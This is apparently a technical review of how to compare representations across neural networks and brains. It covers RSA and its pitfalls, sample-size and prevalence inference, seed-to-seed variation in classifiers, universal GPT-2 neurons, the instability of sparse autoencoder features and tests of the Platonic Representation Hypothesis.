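Clock and Pizza differ in their calculations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that networks can also represent their inputs differently and still give exactly the same outputs. They analyzed linear networks with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

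$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

so the second layer can undo whatever $Q$ does to the first. The distances between stimuli in the middle of the network stay the same only if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

Suppose the middle of a network represents four things by whether they are alive (3 or −3) and whether they are small (1 or −1), with one living and one nonliving thing of each size. If we multiply the size dimension by nine and divide its outgoing weights by nine, the output does not change, but size now dominates the distances between the things. The correlation between the old and new tables of squared distances is about −0.3, so under RSA the two networks would appear to have little in common even though they are functionally identical.

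A network's internal responses can change greatly without changing its outputs on the training data. Braun and colleagues arranged one network's responses into the shape of an elephant while keeping those outputs the same. They then trained a nonlinear network to recognize handwritten digits and rearranged its responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, while its answers on the whole training set stayed the same. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ gives a network with the same representation but a different function.

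Most trained networks probably don't have arbitrary internal representations. The study found that tolerance of noise in the weights forces a linear network into a particular kind of representation, while tolerance of noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not. Tolerance of weight noise favors small weights and responses, and it fully determines the distances between the representations of different stimuli. Common training methods also tend to favor small weights, which may help explain why separately trained networks often look alike. A similar representation could therefore reflect a shared pressure toward small weights and responses as well as a shared function.

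### Evidence that would support a shared mechanism

Researchers can make a stronger case by intervening on both systems. Let $h$ be the activity in a layer of one network and $h'$ the activity in the corresponding layer of another, with a map $R$ such that $hR \approx h'$. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the calculations that turn these activities into outputs. The researcher adds a change $\delta$ to the first network and the translated change $\delta R$ to the second, then checks whether the outputs change in the same way:

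$$f(h+\delta) - f(h) \approx f'(h'+\delta R) - f'(h')$$

A match can have nothing to do with behavior. Braun and colleagues added units that responded to a network's inputs but had no outgoing connections. A map could match these units perfectly, but changing them would not affect the output. Changing the matched units and comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size can catch such matches.

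Interventions helped to separate Clock from Pizza. Zhong and colleagues calculated how the outputs respond to small changes in the representation of each number being added. In the Pizza network, changing either number had almost the same effect (a similarity of 0.99, where 1 is identical), while in the Clock network the effects were quite different (0.33). When they removed all but one circle, the Pizza network failed on pairs a particular distance apart, as expected from its formula, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

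According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, perturbations can also expose differences between living circuits that seem identical. For example, injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons shifts the timing of their rhythm, and these shifts provide information about the strengths of individual connections.

The match should also hold for kinds of stimuli that the researcher did not use to fit the map, because these can separate confounded explanations. But sometimes no new stimuli exist. Modular addition with 59 numbers has only 3,481 possible questions, and Clock and Pizza networks can both answer nearly all of them correctly, so researchers have to look inside the networks to tell them apart.

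If changing one layer has the same effects in two networks, the later layers probably use that layer's activity in the same way, but the earlier layers may have computed it differently. A researcher who claims that the networks share a whole circuit therefore has to test each step of the circuit.

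## How many individuals does a claim about a population need?

Suppose a researcher has found the same response in three monkeys, or the same circuit in three networks, and wants to make a claim about monkeys or networks in general. Whether three are enough depends on the claim:

- The average shows an effect. For example, a brain region responds more to faces than to houses, on average across people.
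- Most individuals show the effect. More than half of people have a region that prefers faces.
- Individuals who differ in one thing also differ in another. People whose region has a stronger preference are better at recognizing faces.

A result can support one of these claims without supporting the others. Depending on the claim, the sample needed ranges from a few individuals to several thousand.

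### Averages over neurons and averages over animals

*What to do if N is two?* (Fries and Maris, 2021) describes a common practice in animal research. A laboratory records 60 neurons in one animal and 40 in another, pools them, and tests whether the 100 neurons fire faster in one condition than in another. A significant result means that the effect probably holds across all the neurons the laboratory could have recorded in those two animals. It provides no evidence about a third animal, and recording a thousand more neurons from the same two would not change that. This method is called a fixed-effects analysis because it treats the set of animals as fixed.

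In a random-effects analysis, the researcher treats the animals as random draws from a population. Each animal contributes one number, such as its average change in firing rate, and the researcher tests whether these numbers are reliably above zero.

The two analyses differ in which errors they count. Suppose $n$ people each complete $T$ trials. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between people's true effects and $\omega^2$ the variance between one person's trials. The squared standard error of the average is

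$$\text{fixed effects: } \frac{\omega^2}{nT} \qquad\qquad \text{random effects: } \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\omega^2}{nT}$$

Running more trials per person shrinks only the term that contains $T$. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) simulated 50 people with 500 trials each, with a standard deviation of 2 between people ($\tau$) and 10 within each person ($\omega$). The standard error of the average is 0.06 with fixed effects and 0.29 with random effects. A researcher who used the smaller figure to generalize beyond the sample would overstate the precision of the average more than fourfold.

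Random-effects tests rarely reach significance in very small samples. Fries and Maris imagine two animals whose neurons fire at 10 spikes per second in one condition. In the other condition, the first animal's rate doubles. For the average increase to be significant, the second animal's rate has to rise by between about 85% and 115%. If it rose by much more, the average increase would not be significant, because the two animals would differ too much.

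A valid test of the population average can still miss effects in individuals. In the simulation with 500 trials, the true population average was zero, but 32 of the 50 people had a significant effect, some positive and some negative. Ince and colleagues also simulated 20 people who all had a brain response, with timing that varied from person to person between 100 and 400 milliseconds. The group average was not significant at any moment, much as a patch of cortex can disappear from a group map when its position varies between people.

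A clear average doesn't guarantee that the effect is common either. Ince and colleagues compared a group in which everyone had an effect of around 4 with a group in which a quarter of people had an effect of around 16 and the rest had almost none. The two groups' averages were not significantly different.

Measures with a floor are especially prone to this problem. Researchers often train a classifier to tell from someone's brain activity which of two things they saw, then test whether the average accuracy across people is above 50%, the chance level. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, point out that true accuracy cannot be below chance, because the amount of information in brain activity cannot be negative. If one person in ten has a true accuracy of 70% and everyone else is at 50%, the population average is 52%. A large enough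 study will find this significantly above chance, even though true accuracy is at chance for 90% of people. The same can happen when researchers average a classifier's accuracy over several networks.

### From a count to a prevalence

To support a claim about most individuals, researchers can test each one separately and count the positive results. Prevalence inference uses this count to estimate the share of the population that has the property. Let $\gamma$ be the prevalence and $\alpha$ the test's false-positive rate. If the test never misses a real case, the expected share of positive results is

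$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\alpha$$

In the simulation where 32 of 50 people tested positive, $\alpha$ was 5%, so the estimated prevalence is $(0.64 - 0.05)/0.95$, or 62%. Ince and colleagues' Bayesian method also gives a range of plausible values, here 47% to 76%. The estimate covers only people who would test positive in the same experiment. Short experiments miss weak effects, so more trials per person tend to raise the estimate, while more people mainly make it more precise.

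The arithmetic is simplest when everyone in the sample has the property. If its prevalence is $\gamma$, the probability that $n$ independently drawn individuals all have it is $\gamma^n$. The 95% lower bound is the prevalence at which this probability is 5%:

$$\gamma_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

When all five individuals studied have a property, the lower bound on its prevalence in the population is 55%. If the true prevalence were any lower, the chance of all five having it would be less than 5%.

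| Individuals tested, all positive | Lower bound with error-free detection | Lower bound with 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 22% | 18% |
| 3 | 37% | 34% |
| 5 | 55% | 53% |
| 10 | 74% | 73% |
| 30 | 90% | 90% |
| 59 | 95% | 95% |

A single exception lowers the bound considerably. With error-free detection, the bound is 74% if all ten individuals have the property and 61% if only nine do.

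The right-hand column uses Fries and Maris's correction for false positives. With one individual, the corrected bound is zero because the only positive result might be false. Missed cases are less harmful because they make the bound lower than necessary but still correct.

The formula also assumes independent draws from the population, so ten copies of one network count as one draw. The researcher must also choose the property in advance. Someone who searches a network until they find an interesting circuit should start counting with the next network, because they would have reported whatever circuit they found in the first.

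Allefeld and colleagues adapted this reasoning to classifiers by using the lowest accuracy in the sample. They reanalyzed scans of 12 people who had looked at objects from four categories. In about half of the voxels where at least some people's activity carried information about the category, the lower bound on prevalence was 70%. That was the highest bound their method could give with 12 people and the number of random shuffles they ran. They propose calling an effect "typical" if more than half of the population has it, though no sample can show that everybody does.

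### The argument about two monkeys

Monkey studies are expensive and ethically difficult, so laboratories usually report results from two animals. Fries and Maris quote a saying from the field: "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth." They calculate that when two monkeys show the same effect, the result establishes only that at least 18% of the population has it. They consider a lower bound below 50% too weak to be useful, so they recommend studying either one animal and drawing conclusions only about that animal, or at least five. One animal is enough to prove that something exists. They give the example of a talking dog, for which hardly any reviewer would demand a larger sample.

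Laurens argues in *The statistical power of three monkeys* that a second animal helps protect against oddities, such as a misplaced electrode or a monkey that solves the task in an unusual way. Suppose 90% of animals give the typical result and 10% give the same odd one. A laboratory with one animal will be misled 10% of the time. With two animals, both will be odd 1% of the time, but they will disagree 18% of the time, leaving the result inconclusive. Laurens therefore prefers three animals and a majority rule, which gives the wrong answer in 2.8% of cases.

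*Neural Recordings, Implant Refinement, and Rethinking Sample Sizes in Non-Human Primate Research* (Psarou, 2025) answers Laurens in a chapter whose co-authors include Fries and Maris. If 20% of animals give the odd result, the majority rule with three animals is wrong 10.4% of the time. To keep the error below 5%, the typical result has to occur in at least 87% of animals, and a researcher who already knew that would have little reason to test more than one. Without assuming such a high prevalence, a result in two animals out of three establishes a prevalence of only 9%.

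Both sides accept the arithmetic, and Laurens derives nearly the same lower bounds. They disagree about what a researcher can assume. A majority rule makes sense when earlier work suggests that almost all animals are alike and the main danger is a botched experiment. It helps little when nobody knows how common the result is, as is usually the case with circuits in networks.

Asaad and Sheth (2024), in *What's the n?*, defend small studies on different grounds. They argue that when a study aims to link one particular brain to its own behavior, it can be rigorous with few subjects if it has enough observations.

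### Linking differences in brains to differences in behavior

Studies that relate differences between people's brains to differences in their behavior need far more participants, because most of the links are weak. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets totaling about 50,000 people. In the most carefully cleaned data, from 3,928 children, it correlated cortical thickness and functional connectivity with 41 measures of background, cognition and mental health. Ignoring sign, the median correlation was 0.01, only 1% were above 0.06, and the largest that held up in new data was 0.16.

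Random error can easily be larger than correlations this small. The standard error of a weak correlation is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.2 for 25 people, which is about the median sample size in brain imaging. Marek and colleagues found that 99% of results from samples of 25 fell within 0.52 of the true value, so two such studies can easily reach opposite conclusions. Significant correlations in small studies are also exaggerated, since a weak correlation reaches significance only when chance inflates it. Even with 1,000 people, half of the significant correlations were at least twice their true size.

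For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $r$ at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{r^2}$$

people. For a correlation of 0.06 this is about 2,200, the same as Marek and colleagues' figure. After they corrected for the enormous number of correlations tested, the requirement rose to 9,500. In samples of under 500 people, about 5% of significant results replicated in a second sample of the same size. With nearly 2,000 people, 25% did.

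Better data on each person can lower these numbers. Noise in either measurement weakens the observed correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{brain}}\, R_{\text{behavior}}}$$

Here $R$ is reliability, the correlation between repeated measurements of the same people. In the children's data it was 0.48 for connectivity and 0.90 for the cognitive tests, so an observed correlation of 0.06 corresponds to a true one of about 0.09. Perfect measurements would reduce the required sample from 2,200 to roughly 940, but a study of 25 people would still be far too small. Marek and colleagues doubt that researchers can reach this theoretical limit. Choosing better brain regions can also help, as Hermosillo and colleagues' high-agreement regions did.

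Others have replied that the number of people is not the only thing that matters. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argue in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that moderate samples can be enough when researchers combine signals from many brain regions into one prediction instead of testing each region separately. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that better study design can also make results more replicable.

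Marek and colleagues exempt comparisons within a person, and studies of brain damage and of interventions, from their warning about small studies because the effects are larger. The ten people in the Midnight Scan Club were enough to show what group averages can miss, though they are too few to link brain layout to intelligence.

Researchers can study links of this kind in networks too. *Position* describes an experiment in which researchers trained hundreds of small models and correlated their attention patterns with their behavior on unfamiliar kinds of data. The nine available seeds of one Pythia model would have been far too few for this unless the link was very strong, because with nine networks a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant.

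### What is a population of networks?

According to *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, researchers can apply Bayesian prevalence inference directly to deep neural networks, but they first have to decide which population of networks the prevalence refers to. Trott notes that a given model's "reference class" is unclear. It might be models trained with the same recipe from different seeds, the different sizes of one model family, or all released language models.

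Networks trained from one recipe with different random seeds come closest to meeting the formula's assumptions. The architecture, training data and settings stay the same, and the random choices in one run don't affect those in another, so the draws are independent. If ten such networks all have a certain circuit, we can be fairly confident that at least 74% of the networks this recipe could produce have it too.

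However, ten seeds support no claim about other architectures. Training more seeds gives a more precise answer about the same recipe, just as recording more neurons from one monkey gives a more precise answer about that monkey. For a claim about recipes in general, the sample size is one and the lower bound is 5%, even if the laboratory trains a thousand seeds.

Adding sizes helps only a little. The four Pythia sizes with nine seeds each make 36 networks, but these are not independent draws from all language models. They share a basic design and training text, and their developers chose the four sizes deliberately. If all 36 had the circuit, the formula would give a lower bound of 92% only by treating them as independent. A consistent result across sizes is a reason to expect the circuit in a somewhat larger Pythia model, but the formula doesn't measure how strong a reason.

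Released models are more varied, but they are not independent draws either. Many developers train on much the same web text and use variants of the transformer. They also make new models by training existing ones further, so some models share an ancestor. Suppose 30 released models descend from six base models, and each descendant has the circuit if its base model does. Finding the circuit in all 30 then counts as only six draws, which give a lower bound of 61%, compared with 90% for 30 independent draws. The bound would be lower still if the six base models shared data or designs.

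Many models also share a main training language. *Position* points out that when developers describe their training data, it is often at least 90% English. Researchers still tend to present findings from such models as facts about language models in general.

Even a question about one training run can be ambiguous in this way. To find out which training examples caused a behavior, some researchers ask what would happen if they reshuffled the data and trained again. Others hold the actual run fixed and ask how each example affected that particular model. *Position* observes that studies often confuse these two questions, although their answers can differ. An example's influence depends partly on when it appears in training, and reshuffling changes that.

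### Many training runs or one deployed model

*Position* argues that a science of AI should explain why training produces a behavior, and that this requires studying many runs and stages of training. Averaging over seeds treats the differences between them as noise, which may be a mistake. When a model is barely able to learn an ability, different seeds can fall into separate clusters that handle new kinds of data in different ways, and an average over the clusters may describe none of them.

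The case for studying stages of training rests partly on past mistakes. Some units in image networks respond to only one class of object, and researchers once hoped these units would explain how the networks classify. Later studies found first that the units harm performance, and then that they are left over from early training. Researchers who looked only at the finished network could easily have mistaken them for an important part of its mechanism.

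A hundred checkpoints from one training run count as one individual, because they are repeated measurements of the same network, like a hundred scans of one person. They can show when a circuit forms in that network, but not how many other networks form it.

Some researchers may reasonably care about only one model. A company that has deployed a model to millions of users needs to know what that model will do, but doesn't need to know whether a retrained copy would behave the same way. *Position* accepts that explaining a single model's outputs is useful for checking products and complying with rules, though it considers such explanations scientifically limited. A fixed-effects analysis is the right choice for this purpose, and it requires a large, representative sample of the inputs the model will receive but no other networks. The conclusions apply only to that set of weights, so the researcher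 has to check them again whenever the company retrains or replaces the model.

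## How much do separately trained networks differ?

Changing the random seed is about the smallest change a researcher can make to a training run, so the differences between networks trained identically except for the seed suggest a minimum for how much networks in general differ. Researchers have compared such networks by whole layers, by single units, and by lists of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, but the feature lists change even when researchers train the SAE twice on the same network.

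### Ten copies of an image classifier

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer image classifier. The copies learned from the same small photographs in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All ten reached similar accuracy, between 84.4% and 85.9%.

The team then showed each copy 1,000 new pictures, 100 from each of ten categories, and compared the copies with RSA. For every layer, they made a distance table covering all 499,500 pairs of pictures. They measured agreement as the squared correlation between two copies' tables, averaged over all 45 pairs of copies.

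The tables were very similar in the first layer, but agreement fell with depth to 44% in the last layer, a correlation of about 0.67. In a second design, with seven layers, agreement fell to 71%. In AlexNet, a larger image network, it fell as low as 62% but recovered to 84% in the second-to-last layer. For the small networks, a new seed changed the tables about as much as training on entirely different pictures from the same categories.

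The networks differed mostly in how they represented individual pictures within a category, including which two were most alike. Distances between categories were fairly similar across the networks. When the team averaged the responses to each category and compared only the distances between those averages, agreement in All-CNN-C's last layer rose from 44% to 88%. Training a classifier rewards separating the categories but hardly constrains the arrangement within each one. Agreement was highest after the first pass through the training data and fell as the networks became more accurate.

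The 44% agreement depends partly on the choice of distance measure. It was calculated with correlation distance, and Euclidean distance gave 74% in the same layer. Training with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, raised the 44% to 65% at the best setting.

Mehrer and colleagues, writing for neuroscientists who use image networks as models of the brain, warned that a single network might fit brain data well or badly by chance. They advised researchers to treat networks like experimental participants and study groups of them. Some researchers now do this. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), for example, trained ten copies of each of three small GPT-style language models and compared all 45 pairs within each kind.

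Later work suggests that the seed doesn't always matter much for brain comparisons. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) trained image networks with five seeds per learning rule and correlated their distance tables with human fMRI data. In the early visual areas, the standard deviation of scores across seeds was at most 0.006. In the primary visual cortex, untrained networks scored 0.031 higher than conventionally trained ones, so the ranking did not depend on the seed. In the inferior temporal cortex, the choice of pictures caused far more uncertainty than the seed did.

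How similar networks appear also depends on the measure used. *Visual perception of liquids* used CKA to compare 100 copies of one network that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. It found very similar activity, with first-layer scores just below 1. This is consistent with Mehrer and colleagues' results, since their copies also agreed closely in the first layer. CKA is also dominated by the largest dimensions of a response, so it can miss the fine disagreement they found within categories.

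### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

RSA and CKA don't measure which unit does what. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) looked for individual neurons that recur across networks trained from different random seeds. The study used five copies each of two small, open language models, GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, and repeated the analysis on a third, Pythia-160M.

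The team recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. To allow for chance matches, they also measured the best correlation after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, roughly as a rotation would. Let $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ be the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and let $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ be the correlation with mixed neuron $j$. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

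$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose correlation with its best partners averaged 0.8 would pass if the average for the mixed neurons was 0.2, but not if it was 0.4.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (1.27%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but higher in GPT2-small (4.16%). Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular letter, some to the token after a comma, and others to medical text. They were usually inactive but occasionally responded strongly, as expected of a neuron that detects a single thing. A universal neuron's best match was about equally good in all four sibling models, and the most similar neurons tended to be at about the same depth in their networks.

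The other 95–99% of neurons may also have counterparts in other networks. Gurnee and colleagues say that there is no principled threshold for universality, and a neuron with an excess correlation of 0.4 still has a recognizable partner. Because networks can also spread the same features across their neurons differently, the result doesn't show how many features recur.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed up by looking for universal neurons at three points in the training of five GPT2-small models and switching those neurons off to test what they do. Many other researchers now study sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of neurons.

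### Several SAEs for one network

An SAE's encoder turns a layer's activity into thousands of numbers, one per feature, most of which are zero. Its decoder gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths, to rebuild the original activity. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

Researchers usually compare two SAEs by measuring the cosine of the angle between their features' directions. A common threshold for a match is 0.7, or about 46 degrees. In GPT2-small, whose layers have 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14, so matches above 0.7 are very unlikely to be due to chance.

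If researchers train two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same network, any difference between their features comes from the SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order and changed only the SAE's seed. They paired the features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

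Two SAEs shared only 42% of their features, and larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the team trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the feature matched to it in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who used only the second SAE might never have found the first feature.

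Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT2-small to estimate how often each feature reappears. On average, a feature from one SAE had a match in about 75% of the others. About half of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 8–10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this difference, the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as words containing "wr", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

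The team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, but a language model could still write explanations for them that scored well. A high-scoring explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

### A region without fixed axes

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs occupy much the same region of the activity space. For example, part of a layer's activity might vary over a flat plane. An SAE has to describe that plane with a few directions, but several sets of directions work about equally well. One SAE may use north and east, and another northeast and southeast. Each of the first SAE's directions is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so none would match under a slightly stricter threshold, even though both SAEs describe the same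 plane.

The team tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but each direction in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The planes were much more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. Some overlap is inevitable because the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space (about 80% for stable features). The paper presents the plane as one way instability can arise and doesn't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

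### Why the figures range from 1% to 93%

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found far less agreement in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, a study of how language models change when they are pruned, which means setting many of their weights to zero. As a check, they trained three to five SAEs with different seeds on each model, and only 1.1–3.9% of the features matched. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found much higher agreement. It trained five SAEs with only 15 features each on a reasoning model, ORZ-7B, and 93.3% of the features matched.

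| Network | Features in dictionary | Training tokens | What counts as a match | Average share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | not comparable (whole sentences) | one-to-one partner | 93.3% |
| GPT2-small | 16,384 | 1 billion | closest decoder direction | about 75% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion | same partner by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | 8 per dimension of the layer | 1.5 million | each is the other's closest | 1.1–3.9% |

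All four studies used a threshold of 0.7 but applied different matching rules. Borobia and colleagues required two features to be each other's closest match, while Gerasimov and colleagues accepted any feature that was close enough, even if several features shared the same match. This difference seems to matter little when SAEs are well trained, since the set of matched features hardly changed when Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one pairing. Paulo and Belrose also tested the encoder, which makes their rule stricter, but neither study shows how much this lowers the figure.

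The amount of training data probably explains most of the low figures. Borobia and colleagues attribute the low figures to their large dictionaries, but Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-2 had more features per dimension of the layer, about 21. Both teams also trained the same type of SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of similar size. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 56% of features were stable and only 1% unstable. They trained on a billion tokens, more than 600 times as many as Borobia and colleagues, who reused each token at least 27 times on average.

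*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with 5 to 50 million tokens to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Yet the 5-million-token SAEs reconstructed the network's activity nearly as well as the reference, so a researcher who checks only reconstruction could stop training long before the features settle. Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M showed the same pattern, with 18% and 15% of features matching after 50 million tokens.

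These figures measure agreement with a better-trained SAE, not between equally trained ones, so they cannot be compared directly with those from the seed studies. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the unstable share fell at first as training data increased, but leveled off near 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

The share of features that match depends heavily on the threshold. In Ghosh and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B after 50 million tokens, 73% of features matched at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. A looser threshold is not necessarily more informative, because the two features in a weakly aligned pair can represent quite different things. In one pair from Gemma 2 2B, with a cosine of around 0.5, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematics and code.

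Separately trained SAEs often agree less when their dictionaries are larger. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia-160M, and the 15-feature SAE fits the pattern, since a small dictionary allows few arbitrary choices. But Gerasimov and colleagues found exceptions. When they quadrupled the dictionary size for Pythia-160M, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 but fell from 14% to 5% in layer 4.

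The type of SAE matters as well. Types differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, and BatchTopK applies the same limit to a whole batch of tokens. The older ReLU type penalizes total activity, and JumpReLU learns a cutoff for each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the types on layer 7 of GPT2-small, with about 60 active features per token:

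| SAE type | Activity explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU type gives the most repeatable features but explains the least activity. JumpReLU explains almost as much as TopK with about a third as many unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary by pooling several SAEs and keeping the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it had few unstable features and explained about as much activity as an ordinary TopK SAE. However, this method requires training several SAEs first.

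### Separating the tool from the networks

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on each of two sibling networks and finds that 40% of the features match. If two SAEs trained on the first network also share only 42% of their features, nearly all of the mismatch between the siblings could come from the SAEs rather than from differences between the networks. The researcher needs both figures to judge how much the networks differ, just as Kong and colleagues needed repeat scans of the same person to interpret the overlap between different people.

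Conversely, two SAEs may end up alike only because they started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, used one seed throughout. They warn that earlier success in matching its features across layers probably depended on this. Borobia and colleagues report that 50–80% of features survived light pruning, far more than the 1–4% that matched across seeds, but the pruning comparison seems to have used SAEs that shared a seed. If so, part of the gap reflects the shared starting point.

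Few researchers have compared SAE features between different language models with these controls. Gerasimov and colleagues mention that Junxuan Wang and others identified corresponding features in language models with different architectures. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Michael Lan and others found in 2024 that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar across language models. Comparing these spaces is a sensible alternative if individual features are partly arbitrary, but it doesn't produce the one-to-one list of shared features that a "periodic table" would need.

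### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Comparing features across networks makes most sense if the networks have learned the same things about the world. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that most recent methods for aligning networks or extracting concepts implicitly assume this. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the idea explicit in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world.

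Their argument starts from an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of things that occur together from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the similarity it assigns to $a$ and $b$ will be, up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The similarity between two things is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and higher if they occur together more often. If rain and umbrellas appear together four times as often as chance predicts in both pictures and descriptions, a vision network and a language network would both give the pair a similarity of $\log 4$. This assumes that pictures and descriptions show the same things together equally often, but real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions made language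 models agree better with vision models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that networks' representations will converge more as the networks get larger and are trained on more tasks. This is because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and a larger network is more likely to find the best one.

To test the hypothesis, they compared nearest neighbors. They gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item $i$, they found the $k$ most similar items according to each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. With $n$ items, and $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ for the two lists, the score is

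$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Better language models were more similar to vision models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another, using photographs of places. Models that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weak models did.

The agreement between vision and language models was still low, with a top score of 0.16 out of 1. At that score, the two models' lists of ten neighbors for each item shared 1.6 on average. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbors with the 1,024 items in the test, so the overlap is real, but most neighbors differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference between the models.

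### Correcting for chance agreement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two reasons larger networks can look more alike than they are. The first is width, because the CKA score that unrelated networks get by chance grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. Some networks in the comparison had eight times as many dimensions as items. The second is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances for a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

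Earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Chun and colleagues, had corrected CKA for the first problem. The new remedy handles both, and it works with any measure. The researcher shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, repeats the entire comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, and does this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed becomes the new zero. If that threshold is $\tau$ and the observed score is $s$, the corrected score is

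$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.50 shrinks to about 0.17 if the threshold is 0.40, and to zero if the threshold is 0.50 or higher.

The team applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following Huh and colleagues' procedure. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, early open models far weaker than current ones. Before the correction, the CKA between a language model and the vision models correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterward the correlation fell to 0.45, and the team saw no systematic increase in CKA with size. When the team measured similarity by nearest neighbors instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85 after the correction.

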